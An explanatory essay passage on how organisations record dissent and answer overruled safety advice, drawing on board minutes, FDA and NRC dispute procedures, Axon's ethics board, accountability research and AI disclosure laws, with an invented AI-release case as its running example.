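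Directors have a personal stake in what board minutes record. Deeken (2024) warns in *Blue Bell Meltdown Serves Up a Double Dip of Danger for Directors* that they can face liability that neither the company nor its insurer will cover.

Delaware has no general rule protecting directors who record their dissent. Section 174 of its General Corporation Law lets directors escape liability for unlawful dividends and share purchases by having their dissent entered in the minutes, but it doesn't cover a decision to release a product. A dissenting director of a Delaware company should still put the objection in writing, because it is good evidence of how they voted and what they knew. Recording an objection doesn't end a director's duty to monitor what happens next.

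Section 8.24(d) also requires only the fact of dissent. The minute "Ms Brandt dissented" would protect Ms Brandt, but the next board could not learn from it why she objected. Provision 8 of the *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), which covers listed companies, goes slightly further. It is published by the FRC, Britain's regulator of corporate reporting. When directors have concerns about the running of the board or the company that "cannot be resolved", the minutes should record those concerns, though companies may depart from the provision if they explain why. The FRC's non-mandatory *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) suggests that minutes of significant decisions also include the issues raised and the reasons for the decision. It adds that boards may want to review such decisions after carrying them out.

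### Resigning over a disagreement

A director who can't accept a decision may resign. If the company's shares trade on a US exchange, the company must normally report the resignation within four business days on Form 8-K, a public notice of important events. Item 5.02(a) of the form applies when a director resigns, or refuses to stand again, because of a disagreement over the company's "operations, policies or practices". The company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director has written about it. It must also show the director its account and file any reply.

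The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, reads "disagreement" broadly. In 2006 Tom Perkins left the board of Hewlett-Packard over the way its chair had handled an investigation into leaks. The SEC took action against the company for reporting his resignation without the reason. SEC staff now cite the case to show that an argument about the board's process can count as a disagreement. A director who resigned because the board had refused to hear from a safety evaluator would therefore have a good claim to be covered.

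A departing director's right of reply can let investors read both sides of a dispute. In 2022, the biotechnology company ZIVO filed as Exhibit 17 a letter in which a departing director disputed the company's version of events and complained of getting only a few hours to review it.

Many disagreements are never publicly disclosed. *The Sound of Silence* (2024), a study of director resignations, examined several departures where strong evidence pointed to a dispute with the company but the company's disclosures did not mention it. A director who wants another board seat has good reason to cite other commitments when resigning. The board can also decline to renominate a critic, which SEC staff say does not by itself require a Form 8-K. Companies without public investors generally don't have to file the form.

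In Britain, a non-executive director who resigns with unresolved concerns should send the chair a written statement for circulation to the board. Investors don't automatically see it, so it is a weaker check than the American letter. But the British code also covers directors who stay, and their objections are usually more useful because those directors can still change what the company does.

### A sample minute

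Here is how the board of the invented AI company might record its decision on the evaluator's advice. It meets on 29 May, the day after the chief executive signed the written reasons for going ahead.

| The minute | Why the line is there |
|---|---|
| "All five directors attended. The evaluator's lead tester joined for the first 40 minutes." | The directors heard the advice from the person who gave it, and for longer than the five minutes on Boeing's agenda. |
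| "The directors received the evaluator's full report on 26 May. It is attached, unedited." | They had three days to read it. Attaching it makes it a board paper, which shareholders can ask to inspect. |
| "The evaluator got malware help from the model in 6 of 50 attempts. It recommended a four-week delay, for a fix and a second test." | The finding and the recommendation are separate, as in the chief executive's written reasons. |
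| "The directors asked if the public filter would stop this. Management reported one success in 50 attempts with the filter on. The evaluator replied that 50 attempts were too few to rely on." | The board asked a question and heard both answers. Blue Bell's directors had heard mostly good news. |
| "Management put the chance of a serious incident that the delay would prevent at 1%, and the evaluator put it at 3%. The board would accept either." | The board is choosing to accept a risk, so it can't later blame uncertain data. |
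| "By four votes to one, the board rejected the delay, because it would cost $50 million in broken contracts. Most of any harm would fall on people outside the company." | The real reason is on the page, along with who bears the risk. |
| "Ms Brandt dissented: 'The $50 million is our loss and the harm would be other people's. Nobody has asked the customers if they would wait.'" | Her vote is on record, and so is a point that somebody could check with a few phone calls. |
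| "The chief executive will suspend accounts after three failed attempts, fix the weakness by 29 June, and report confirmed malware cases monthly. The company will withdraw the model if there are ten before 1 September, or if anyone publishes the rewording." | The board has set itself a reason to return to the decision, and a named person has to bring the figures. |
| "The board took legal advice on the contracts. A separate note records it." | The company can protect the legal advice without blacking out the safety discussion. |
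| "The directors approved this minute before the meeting closed." | At the next meeting, the model would already be on sale and the directors might know how it had turned out. |

The 3% figure and the sentence about people outside the company show that the directors understood the risk they were taking, which is the main thing they would need to prove. A company lawyer would probably want to strike out both, but that would remove this evidence and leave Ms Brandt's objection referring to a trade-off that appears nowhere else in the record.

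## Recording dissent by staff and panel members

Ms Brandt could put her objection in the minutes because she was a director. The head of security at the same invented company also wanted to delay the release, but employees and outside panel members can insist on a record of their dissent only if the organisation or a law lets them.

### What a vote count leaves out

Suppose five specialists advising the company each estimate the chance that a delay would prevent a serious incident. Three say 2%, one says 10% and one says 14%. The company's break-even point is still 5%, so the panel votes three to two for release. But the average of the five estimates is 6%, which favours delay.

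When two panel members are more pessimistic than the rest, the panel's average isn't automatically a better guide than their view. They may be alarmists, or they may have read test logs that the others didn't. The chief executive needs their reasons to tell the difference, but an agreed summary is unlikely to include them, because members negotiate the wording until it is vague enough for everyone to sign, such as "members expressed a range of views".

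A signed minority statement preserves the reason and the name of someone who can be asked about it. The head of security might write:

> I would wait the four weeks. The filter stopped 49 of 50 attempts, but all 50 used the evaluator's wording, and attackers will try others that we have not tested. If I am right, most of the malware cases we confirm this summer will involve wordings we never tried.

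### Eteplirsen: a split panel and an overruled review team

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells, and most die young. In 2015 the company Sarepta asked the FDA to approve eteplirsen, a drug meant to help about 13% of patients produce a shortened form of the protein. The dispute was about accelerated approval, the route the FDA later used for aducanumab, with the amount of dystrophin in the boys' muscles as the surrogate endpoint.

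On 25 April 2016 an FDA advisory committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval of eteplirsen, and 7 to 3 against standard approval, with three abstentions. Borio (2016), the FDA's acting chief scientist, noted in the memo *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* that three of the six votes for accelerated approval came from the consumer representative and the two patient representatives. The other ten members voted 7 to 3 against it. Patients may reasonably accept more risk than a statistician would, but the committee was voting on the strength of the evidence.

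The FDA's reviewers also wanted to refuse the drug. In a trial that began with 12 boys, dystrophin averaged 0.93% of the normal level after 180 weeks, but few usable samples from before treatment remained for comparison. Better samples, which arrived in June from another 12 boys, showed an average rise of about 0.3% of the normal level. Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for the review, thought patients would need levels of 10% or more, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*.

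Janet Woodcock, the director of the FDA's drug centre, accepted that the rise was tiny but rejected any fixed threshold. She argued that regulators worry too much about approving a drug that fails and too little about refusing one that works. Eteplirsen seemed fairly safe, and there was no other treatment for what she called "a fatal disease in children" (quoted in Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*). She also thought the FDA should accept more uncertainty when it used accelerated approval.

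Woodcock's handling of the staff is harder to defend. She told them on 4 May, before she had seen even drafts of their written reviews, that she had reached a different conclusion. She signed her decision to approve on 14 July, two days before Unger signed his memo recommending refusal.

### The appeal

The FDA's drug centre had a procedure for disputes like this one. A temporary panel, usually with one member from a list the dissenter supplied, could have reviewed the science and advised Woodcock. Unger and Woodcock agreed to skip the panel. It might have taken another 50 working days, and Unger thought it pointless because Woodcock had made up her mind.

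Unger (2016) filed *Agency Scientific Dispute*, a 27-page appeal to the commissioner's office. A standing board chaired by Luciana Borio reviewed it first, but could examine only whether the centre had followed a fair process. The board interviewed both sides and one reviewer who asked to remain anonymous. The board found that Unger had been able to make his case, partly through "perseverance" and "perhaps dint of personality", and did not recommend sending the decision back to Woodcock.

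But the board also feared that Woodcock's early involvement had discouraged debate. The anonymous reviewer knew the research on dystrophin levels well and found new arguments about it in Woodcock's draft decision, but did not comment because the outcome seemed settled. Nobody except Woodcock had formally reviewed Unger's scientific objections, so she had "resolved the conflict in her own favor". The board urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or appoint experts to do it. Borio added, as her own view, that the data did not support approval.

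In his memo of 16 September, Califf called the decision "a matter of reasoned expert opinion and judgment", as BioPharma Dive reported, and deferred to Woodcock. He later explained that he did not think a political appointee should decide on individual products (BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016)). That principle is respectable and would have protected the FDA's scientists in the Plan B case. In the Sarepta case, it meant that Califf ended a scientific dispute by ruling on who had the authority to settle it.

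### What the file showed, and what happened later

The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September and made Califf's memo public the same day. Outsiders could see that both sides agreed the drug raised dystrophin slightly but disagreed about whether so small a rise was likely to help. They could also see that Woodcock had told the board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and could not afford to keep studying its drugs without approval, which are reasons that would rarely appear in an approval letter. She might not have had to explain this to anyone if Unger hadn't appealed.

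The dissenters' own words preserved details that a summary would probably have lost. Sarepta had promoted a 2013 paper reporting large rises in dystrophin. Unger said a single technician had read the paper's images on an old monitor in a sunlit room, and had to stop around midday because of the glare. Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction* reports that he thought the paper should probably be retracted, and that its lead author called the criticism "unfounded". Retraction Watch has twice corrected that article, most recently in March 2026, for crediting Unger's words to Califf. This mistake is easy to make when a decision-maker's memo quotes the dissent, which is a good reason to publish the dissent separately as well.

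Later evidence supports the reviewers more than Woodcock. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended refusing eteplirsen in 2018 and confirmed its view when Sarepta asked it to reconsider. The follow-up trial also ran late. A senior FDA official complained about the delay while granting Sarepta's appeal over a similar drug, golodirsen, which Unger had opposed on much the same grounds (Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*). In November 2025 Sarepta announced that a trial of golodirsen and another sister drug had missed its main goal. This result weakens the argument that small rises in dystrophin are likely to help, although the trial did not test eteplirsen itself.

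### Dissent in drug approval files

Whenever the FDA approves a new drug, US law (21 U.S.C. 355(l)(2)) requires it to publish a summary review that notes disagreements within the review team and how they were resolved, along with an explanation of any "nonconcurrence" with the review's conclusions. A division or office director who disagrees with the summary writes a separate review. Once a scientific review is final, neither managers nor the reviewer may alter it.

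The ban on alterations may be the most valuable part, because it stops managers from softening an objection. The main gap is that the duty applies only to approvals. If the FDA refuses a drug that its reviewers wanted to approve, as it did with Plan B, this provision does not require it to publish their dissent.

The FDA's procedure for internal disputes is looser. Its guidance, updated in 2021, lists good practices such as requiring a written statement to start a formal dispute, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that each centre can choose whether to adopt them. The federation interviewed 30 current and former committee members in 2024. One of them wanted more openness about why leaders overrule staff, and said these decisions are never about evidence only.

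### Named dissent in Europe

The EMA's committee on human medicines has one member from each EU country and up to five additional experts. It tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a recommendation to approve a drug needs votes from more than half of all members entitled to vote, including any who are absent.

EMA's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024) require members who disagree with an opinion to give their reasons in writing. The committee must name them in the opinion and attach their statements, and the agency makes the reasons public. Members from Norway and Iceland have no vote, but the opinion records their positions separately. Other members must vote yes or no, so they can't abstain as three of the FDA's advisers did on eteplirsen. A member with doubts can still explain them in the written statement.

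Because the rule covers every split opinion, a dissenter does not have to start a formal dispute the way Unger did. The drawback is that members are open to pressure from the governments that appoint them for three-year terms. Under the rules, governments should not give members instructions that conflict with their duties, but a member who hopes for another term may follow a government's wishes without being told to.

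### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one of the most detailed systems for staff dissent. An employee who disagrees with a draft document can use the "non-concurrence" process. After the agency has taken a position, the employee can file a "differing professional opinion". These are the steps under the rules approved in July 2023 (NRC, 2023), with time goals in business days.

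| Step | What happens | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | The employee describes the agency's position, their own view, the consequences of ignoring it and the alternatives. They may suggest panel members. | None |
| Screening | A programme manager checks that the case qualifies and may try to settle it informally. | 10 days, plus 10 for informal talks |
| Panel | Normally three people, including one from the employee's list. The chair normally comes from another office. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee, then reports. | 10 to appoint, 75 to report |
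| Decision | The head of the office that took the disputed position decides and gives written reasons. The panel's report is not binding. | 30 |
| Appeal | The employee has 15 days to appeal. The first decision-maker answers in writing, and the agency's top manager or the commissioners decide. | 77 in total |
| Release | If the employee asks, managers consider publishing the file, with redactions if necessary. | None |

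The panel gives the dissenter a review of the substance by people who did not take the original decision, which Unger never got. The agreed summary of issues also makes it harder to answer a weaker version of the objection. The appeal matters because the office whose position is in dispute still makes the first decision. Employees must carry out the final decision even if they still disagree. Contractors can file an objection but cannot appeal.

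A dissenter could wait about ten months for the full process even if the agency met its goals of 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, which it did not always do. In March 2026 the NRC cut the goal for a differing professional opinion to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Congress had told the agency to keep delays in proportion to the safety importance of each dispute. Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else until it is finished, which should shorten the wait.

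The faster approach is open to doubt, though. Under the old rules the panel alone had 75 days. The NRC tested the faster approach on two cases, both non-concurrences about drafts. It also now ranks each dispute by its importance for safety at the start, and spends less time and effort on those that rank low. That is sensible for trivial complaints, but employees often dissent because they think their managers have underestimated a danger, and someone screening the dispute quickly could make the same mistake.

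Staff use the two procedures at most about ten times a year, while the agency takes thousands of decisions. The low number could mean that informal discussion works well or that people are afraid to file. The rules forbid reprisals and tell managers not to mark anyone down for taking part. The 2023 revision drew on a 2018 study of reprisal and its "chilling effect" at the agency. Even a complete list of outcomes would reveal little about retaliation, because there are so few cases and the list would leave out everyone who decided not to file.

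### Resigning from Axon's ethics board

Some advisers resign when they think recording their dissent is no longer enough, as three FDA advisers did over aducanumab. An even larger group resigned from the outside AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police cameras.

In spring 2022 Axon's ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, meant for situations where police might otherwise shoot someone. The board also set out the controls it would want if the company went ahead, and began writing a public report. On 2 June, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much bigger plan to place such drones in schools and other public places, linked to live surveillance cameras. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the board had studied the drones for more than a year but had never considered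 them as an answer to mass shootings.

Nine members resigned four days later. Their *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022) acknowledged that they were only advisers and that Axon had rejected their advice before. Axon had also followed some of it, for instance by keeping facial recognition out of its products. They could not accept that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them and ignored their pleas to hold back. Only eight people had voted against the small trial, so at least one of the nine had not voted against it. The statement does not identify that person or explain the four votes in favour, so even a signed dissent can leave out individual views when nine people share it.

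Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, saw the drones as something like fire sprinklers, installed in advance to limit a disaster. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that he regretted the members had left before the company "had a chance to address their technical questions". He had a point, since Axon had only announced the drones and could still have taken advice on the details. Barry Friedman, one of the nine, replied that any drone was at least a couple of years away, so there had been no need to bypass the board.

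The resignations worked quickly. Smith said Axon was "pausing work on this project" (Futurism), a pause the 8 to 4 vote had not achieved. But the nine gave up what they had described as an unparalleled view of the products that police suppliers were planning. When Axon bought a company that makes military drones in 2023, the nine could comment only as outsiders.

### Named or anonymous

Naming dissenters lets readers judge their expertise and ask them further questions, and lets colleagues credit them if they turn out to have been right. It also makes retaliation easier, and some people will speak only if nobody can identify them. The eteplirsen file would be much less informative without the anonymous reviewer, who described meetings with patients' families as "intimidating" and said the team never knew whether it was discussing science or politics. In June 2025, former NRC commissioners,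 managers and staff discussed the agency's culture, including its procedures for dissent, under a rule against revealing who said what (Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025)).

Anonymity is hard to keep in a small team. Borio's memo refers to the anonymous reviewer sometimes as "he or she" and sometimes as "he", and colleagues could probably have identified the reviewer from the arguments anyway. The NRC's procedure does not allow wholly anonymous filings, but an employee can ask a manager to file on their behalf and relay messages. The agency warns that this may not protect the employee's identity if someone requests the records. Under US drug law, the published file names the officials who took part in an approval only if they consent.

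For employees, the best arrangement is probably a signed statement in the internal file and a published version that gives the writer's role, and the name only if the writer agrees. Outside advisers need less protection because the organisation doesn't control their careers, and the public has more reason to know who they are, so Europe's practice of naming them seems right.

The evidence on retaliation at the FDA is mixed. Lincoln Daily News reported that at least two members of the eteplirsen team left the agency or were about to leave after the dispute, and that the lead reviewer, Ronald Farkas, had left by the time the drug was approved. John Jenkins, who ran the office of new drugs and had sided with Unger, told Califf that he worried about leaving the office to Woodcock when he retired (Pink Sheet's *Woodcock's 'Bias' In Sarepta Case Made Jenkins Worry About Future Drug Reviews*). Califf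 insisted that the staff were "not adversaries" (Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's Aftermath*). Unger, the most visible dissenter, was still running his office three years later and opposed the company's next drug.

Unger and the anonymous reviewer both said they had held back comments on Woodcock's draft because they thought she had already decided, and neither blamed the existence of a record. It is still reasonable to fear that people will write more cautiously if they expect others to read their objections, and anyone too frightened of the record to speak would not appear in it. If Unger's and the reviewer's experience is typical, managers who want candour should ask for dissent before they say which way they are leaning.

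Dissent can also be too easy to record, so that an employee can object to every risky decision and be proved right whenever one goes wrong. The NRC discourages this by asking objectors, on its form, to describe the consequences of ignoring the objection and to suggest alternatives. Someone who only wants to be on record as worried will find these hard to supply.

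## Whether having to explain changes decisions

Written reasons, reply deadlines and dissent records take time. Part of the case for them is that people decide better when they expect to have to explain themselves. Psychologists have tested this idea for decades under the name "accountability". Their results suggest that it is true only under certain conditions, some of which are hard to meet when an executive overrules an expert.

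### Timing and audience

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. People tend to think more carefully if they know before making a judgment that they will have to justify how they reached it to someone whose views they don't know. If they learn this only afterwards, they tend to defend what they did. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that people also need to respect the audience they answer to.

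*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, is more positive, reporting many good effects on individual decisions. It notes, however, that laboratory findings don't always carry over to public bodies. Its results may be more positive partly because researchers mostly test the forms of accountability they expect to work.

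In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their opinions on the death penalty, affirmative action quotas, a freeze on nuclear weapons and university tuition fees. The researchers promised a randomly chosen group that their answers would stay confidential. They told the rest to expect to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation, and described that participant as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. In each group, some people wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, while others marked their position first.

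Two scorers then rated the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. A flat statement that the death penalty is barbaric scored 1. A statement that some crimes deserve death, but that the writer worried about executing an innocent person, scored 3. These were the average scores.

| Expected listener | Wrote thoughts, then took a position | Took a position, then wrote thoughts |
|---|---|---|
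| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

When people expected to explain their views to a stranger, their thinking became more complex if they had not yet taken a position, and simpler if they had. Taking a position did no harm unless people also expected to defend it, since the small difference in the top row could easily be chance.

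People who knew their listener's politics, and wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, also shifted those opinions towards the listener's. On a seven-point scale of liberalism, they averaged about 5.5 for a liberal listener and 4.4 for a conservative one, compared with 4.8 when they expected no listener. Such a shift may only be in what people say. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts distinguishes between changing what analysts say they think and changing how they actually think.

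The experiment has two important limits. It measured how complex people's thoughts were, and a complex argument can still be wrong. Every accountable participant also knew about the conversation from the start, so the experiment shows the effect of committing early, which differs slightly from the effect of learning late that one must explain.

But decision-makers who overrule advice may well have committed themselves early, as the FDA's Janet Woodcock did on eteplirsen. The chief executive of the invented AI company had already planned, before the evaluator reported, to release on 1 June, and knew that the evaluator wanted a delay. Written reasons dated 28 May might therefore be little more than a better defence of the planned release. The company could ask the chief executive to write out the case on both sides before stating a view. It could also pick one of several reviewers at random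 to read the final reasons, so that the chief executive can't write to please a particular reader. It is uncertain whether these steps would work on someone with $50 million of contracts at stake.

Executives also answer to people who care about things other than accuracy. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies discussed an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to their own constituency, even if it wasn't the most accurate. A chief executive who expects questions from investors as well as a safety evaluator could easily do the same.

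### Weaker results in later tests

In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported that people were less likely to keep putting money into a failing investment if they had to justify how they decided, and more likely to do so if they had to answer for the result. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did not find this effect when they repeated the experiment as closely as they could, so they ran another with a stronger form of accountability. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a public list of replications, records their 2021 attempt as a failure. A reliable effect would be a strong argument for making executives explain their reasoning.

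Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, had people make a series of judgments and justify a random selection of them. Having to justify a judgment only made people less confident, without making the judgment more accurate or changing how they reached it. Lower confidence might be useful in an executive who is about to dismiss a warning, but it isn't the improvement that supporters of written reasons usually promise.

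*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of nine laboratory experiments with 1,080 participants, compared people who had to answer for how they worked with people who had to answer for their results. It found no clear difference in performance overall. People did better on simple tasks when they had to answer for how they worked, by nearly one standard deviation (a large gap), and better on complex tasks when they had to answer for results, by about half a standard deviation.

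The meta-analysis is a weak basis for choosing between checking later how a decision turned out and inspecting the reasons for it. It seems to support checking outcomes when a decision is complex, as releasing an AI model surely is. But only three of the experiments used simple tasks, and the raters gave their lowest complexity score to thinking up ideas for a new product, which many people would call hard. The comparison also leaves out people who faced no accountability, so it can't show whether either kind is better than none.

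### Comply or explain

Since the 1990s, Britain's code for listed companies has let a company depart from a provision if it says why, a rule known as "comply or explain". The code provides large-scale evidence about a duty to explain, but it gives general advice, whereas an evaluator's report concerns one decision. The evidence is also correlational, because the code applied to every listed company at once and left no comparison group.

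Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, read the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from the end of 1998 to mid-2004. They checked eight provisions, such as having an audit committee and limiting executives' notice periods to a year. Companies departed from a provision in 1,576 of 10,288 cases and gave no explanation for 17% of the departures. For a typical provision, about two in ten departures had no explanation, six had an unconvincing one and two had a genuine one.

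Arcot and colleagues counted an explanation as genuine if it gave specific facts that a reader could check, whether or not it was a good business reason. BBA met this test by explaining that it had not chosen a senior independent director in 1998 because three of its outside directors had joined within the past year and the board wanted time to settle. Reuters said in 1999 only that it considered such an appointment "unnecessary at present", which failed. The EPA's claim that its approach to fine particles was "more appropriate" would have failed too.

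Average compliance with the code rose from 77% to 91% over the period, and it rose most on the two provisions that were new or much stricter than in the previous code. This suggests that the code had some effect, although those provisions also had the most room to improve. But individual companies rarely improved their explanations, and most repeated the same poor one each year until they complied. Only one company in the sample stopped complying with a provision and gave a specific reason that was more than temporary. The duty to explain seems to have pushed companies to comply without making them think much harder about exceptions.

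Poor explanations survived partly because investors paid little attention to them. The supermarket chain Morrisons departed from six of the eight provisions, with a poor explanation or none, and its shareholders apparently raised no objection while its results were good. It appointed its first outside director in March 2005, after a run of profit warnings. Morrisons is a single case, but the share prices point the same way. Companies that complied or gave specific reasons returned about 5% a year more than companies that gave vague reasons or none, a gap that should have shrunk if many investors had been using the explanations to choose shares. (The gap doesn't show that explaining makes a company perform better. Well-run companies may simply write better explanations.)

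The newest official review, the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), published on 12 November, found that 39 of 100 companies departed from at least one provision of the code, up from 25 the year before. Some clearly explained their reasons, the risks and what they had done to reduce them, but the quality of explanations was inconsistent. Companies also too often reported what the board had discussed or decided without saying what changed as a result. A year earlier, the FRC (2025) had said that explanations were becoming clearer and more specific. The two reviews cover different versions of the code, so the rise in departures may partly reflect the new rules.

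More departures from the code could be good news. In March the FRC (2026) complained that investors and their advisers treat departures with suspicion, so companies declare full compliance even when another arrangement would suit them better. A former supporter of the system, writing in IoD's *From principles to prosperity the time has come to apply and explain*, thinks it has outlived its usefulness, and asks "why bother" departing from the code when any company that does so risks the anger of shareholders and the media.

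Safety advice could suffer from the same problem. If refusing a recommendation takes three signed pages and accepting it takes one line, a busy chief executive may accept bad advice. This is tolerable when following the advice has few downsides. In the invented case, delaying the new model would do harm if the older one, still on sale, had worse weaknesses.

### Why adoption rates are poor evidence

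Public replies might make organisations adopt more safety recommendations, because refusing in public is embarrassing. But a public refusal also embarrasses the adviser, who can avoid it by asking for less.

Suppose a safety adviser makes ten cheap and ten expensive recommendations a year. The company adopts nine of the cheap ones and three of the expensive ones, or 60% overall. A new rule then makes it reply in public. The adviser stops making eight of the expensive recommendations because it expects the company to reject them. The company still adopts nine cheap ones, and it adopts one of the other two expensive ones. Its adoption rate rises to 83%, but it makes one expensive safety improvement a year instead of three.

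The figures from real trackers are open to the same doubt. The tally kept by Meta's Oversight Board doesn't include recommendations the board decided not to make. The inspector of the Torrance County detention facility could have had a perfect score by leaving out the one recommendation that the immigration agency refused. Organisations would also have made some of the recommended changes anyway, especially after an accident had already alarmed them.

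A better study would have independent experts rate how demanding each recommendation was, then compare recommendations that received a public reply with equally demanding ones that did not. The best study would randomise the order in which a large organisation's departments introduced public replies. Researchers would still need to check whether advisers in departments with public replies began making less demanding recommendations.

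### Ways around a duty to explain

A duty to explain applies only when there is advice to reject, so an organisation can avoid it most easily by not asking for advice. The evidence on avoidance comes from single cases, which show that it is possible but not how often it happens. The FDA, for example, has had fewer chances to disagree with its committees since it began calling fewer meetings, whatever its reasons for doing so. An organisation can prevent this kind of avoidance by listing in advance the events that require outside advice, and by publishing a reason whenever it doesn't seek that advice. Experts would then spend some of their time on easy cases that don't need their advice. A company might also describe a new model as a minor update to avoid a required consultation.

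Narrowing the questions put to experts is harder to spot, because the organisation can still show that it consulted them, as the FDA could with aducanumab. Advisers should see the questions in draft and be able to add their own. This takes time, and advisers will sometimes raise subjects they know little about. An AI company would also have to show them more of its confidential information.

The FDA's panel on peptides showed that the choice of advisers can matter a great deal. Letting an outside body choose some of the advisers, for fixed terms and with their interests published, would make it harder to pick a friendly panel. But in a small field, many of the people who know most have worked for the company or a rival, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude them. A company can also consult four evaluators and mention only the two who agreed with it. It could easily address this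 by publishing the names of everyone it consulted, although some evaluators may prefer to remain anonymous.

Spoken advice leaves no record for the decision-maker to answer. For example, nobody kept minutes when Boeing's directors held a call about the first 737 MAX crash. The simplest remedy is for the adviser to write up any spoken advice within a day, send it to the decision-maker and keep a copy. But people voice half-formed worries more freely when nobody is taking notes, and those worries are often worth hearing. A reasonable compromise is to require a note only when an adviser recommends delaying, restricting or stopping something. Executives could still get around this rule by encouraging advisers to avoid making a recommendation.

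The comply-or-explain studies suggest that an organisation can also avoid explaining why it departed from advice by claiming to have followed it. The code that Arcot and colleagues studied called for a clear division between running the board and running the business. At Wilson Bowden, one man was both chairman and chief executive, yet in 2001 the board said it considered the code's requirements "satisfied". The adviser is best placed to contradict such a claim, so the organisation could ask the adviser to state publicly whether the decision followed the advice, much as the NTSB does when it grades replies to its recommendations. The adviser would need access to the organisation after the decision and would need to be paid for the extra work.

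## What is published, when, and who may remove parts of it

An evaluator can tell the public that a company overruled its advice only if the evaluator's contract allows it. Evaluators usually sign confidentiality agreements before testing an unreleased model, and these give the company some control over what they publish and when. Government agencies have handled such secrets for much longer, and in their systems the organisation under review can usually ask for information to stay secret but doesn't make the final decision.

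### Refusal letters and audit reports

When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must by law publish the summary review within 48 hours, unless the review needs redactions, and the rest of the file within 30 days. The agency first removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The company can argue that a passage is confidential, but the FDA decides.

For decades the FDA treated its refusal letters as confidential, so companies could describe a refusal largely as they liked. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA, who could read the letters, compared 61 of them with the companies' announcements. In 18% of cases the company had issued no press release, and in 21% its press release gave none of the FDA's reasons. In 32 of the letters the FDA had asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness, but only 19 of those companies mentioned it.

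In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters refusing products it had since approved. Many of the letters were already in the approval files. That September it added 89 that the public had never seen, and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. Investors and patients can now compare a company's account of a refusal with the letter itself.

Inspectors general must post their reports within days, but they leave out classified material and other information that the law protects. Too much can be left out when the audited agency decides what is sensitive. In January 2015 John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, published an audit of computer security at Kennedy airport in New York. He had to black out several passages because the audited agency, the Transportation Security Administration, had marked them as sensitive. Roth publicly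 objected that the marking was unjustified. Congress could still read the full text.

### What AI laws make developers disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, so an efficient developer could build a very capable model that falls outside it. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use outside experts to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved.

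SB 53 does not require a developer to hire an evaluator, publish the evaluator's report or disclose its recommendations. In the invented case, the company could report that an evaluator had tested the model for malware and leave out the request for a four-week delay. This would be legally risky, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law applies that term only to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and much safety advice concerns smaller harms.

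Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and explain each redaction as far as they can without revealing the protected information. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so the state could later check whether a developer had claimed a trade secret to hide an embarrassing test result.

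Reports to an authority are separate from publication. Under SB 53, large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The public can't get these summaries through a records request. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, was amended in early 2026 and now closely follows the Californian law.

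The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Its requirements for outside evaluation are stricter than those in either American law. Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test any model that could pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm across the EU. They can skip this if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model explaining whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision to go ahead.

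| | What the public gets | What an authority gets in confidence | Must the developer answer advice it rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A framework, and a summary with each new model of how far outside evaluators were involved | Summaries of risk from internal use | No |
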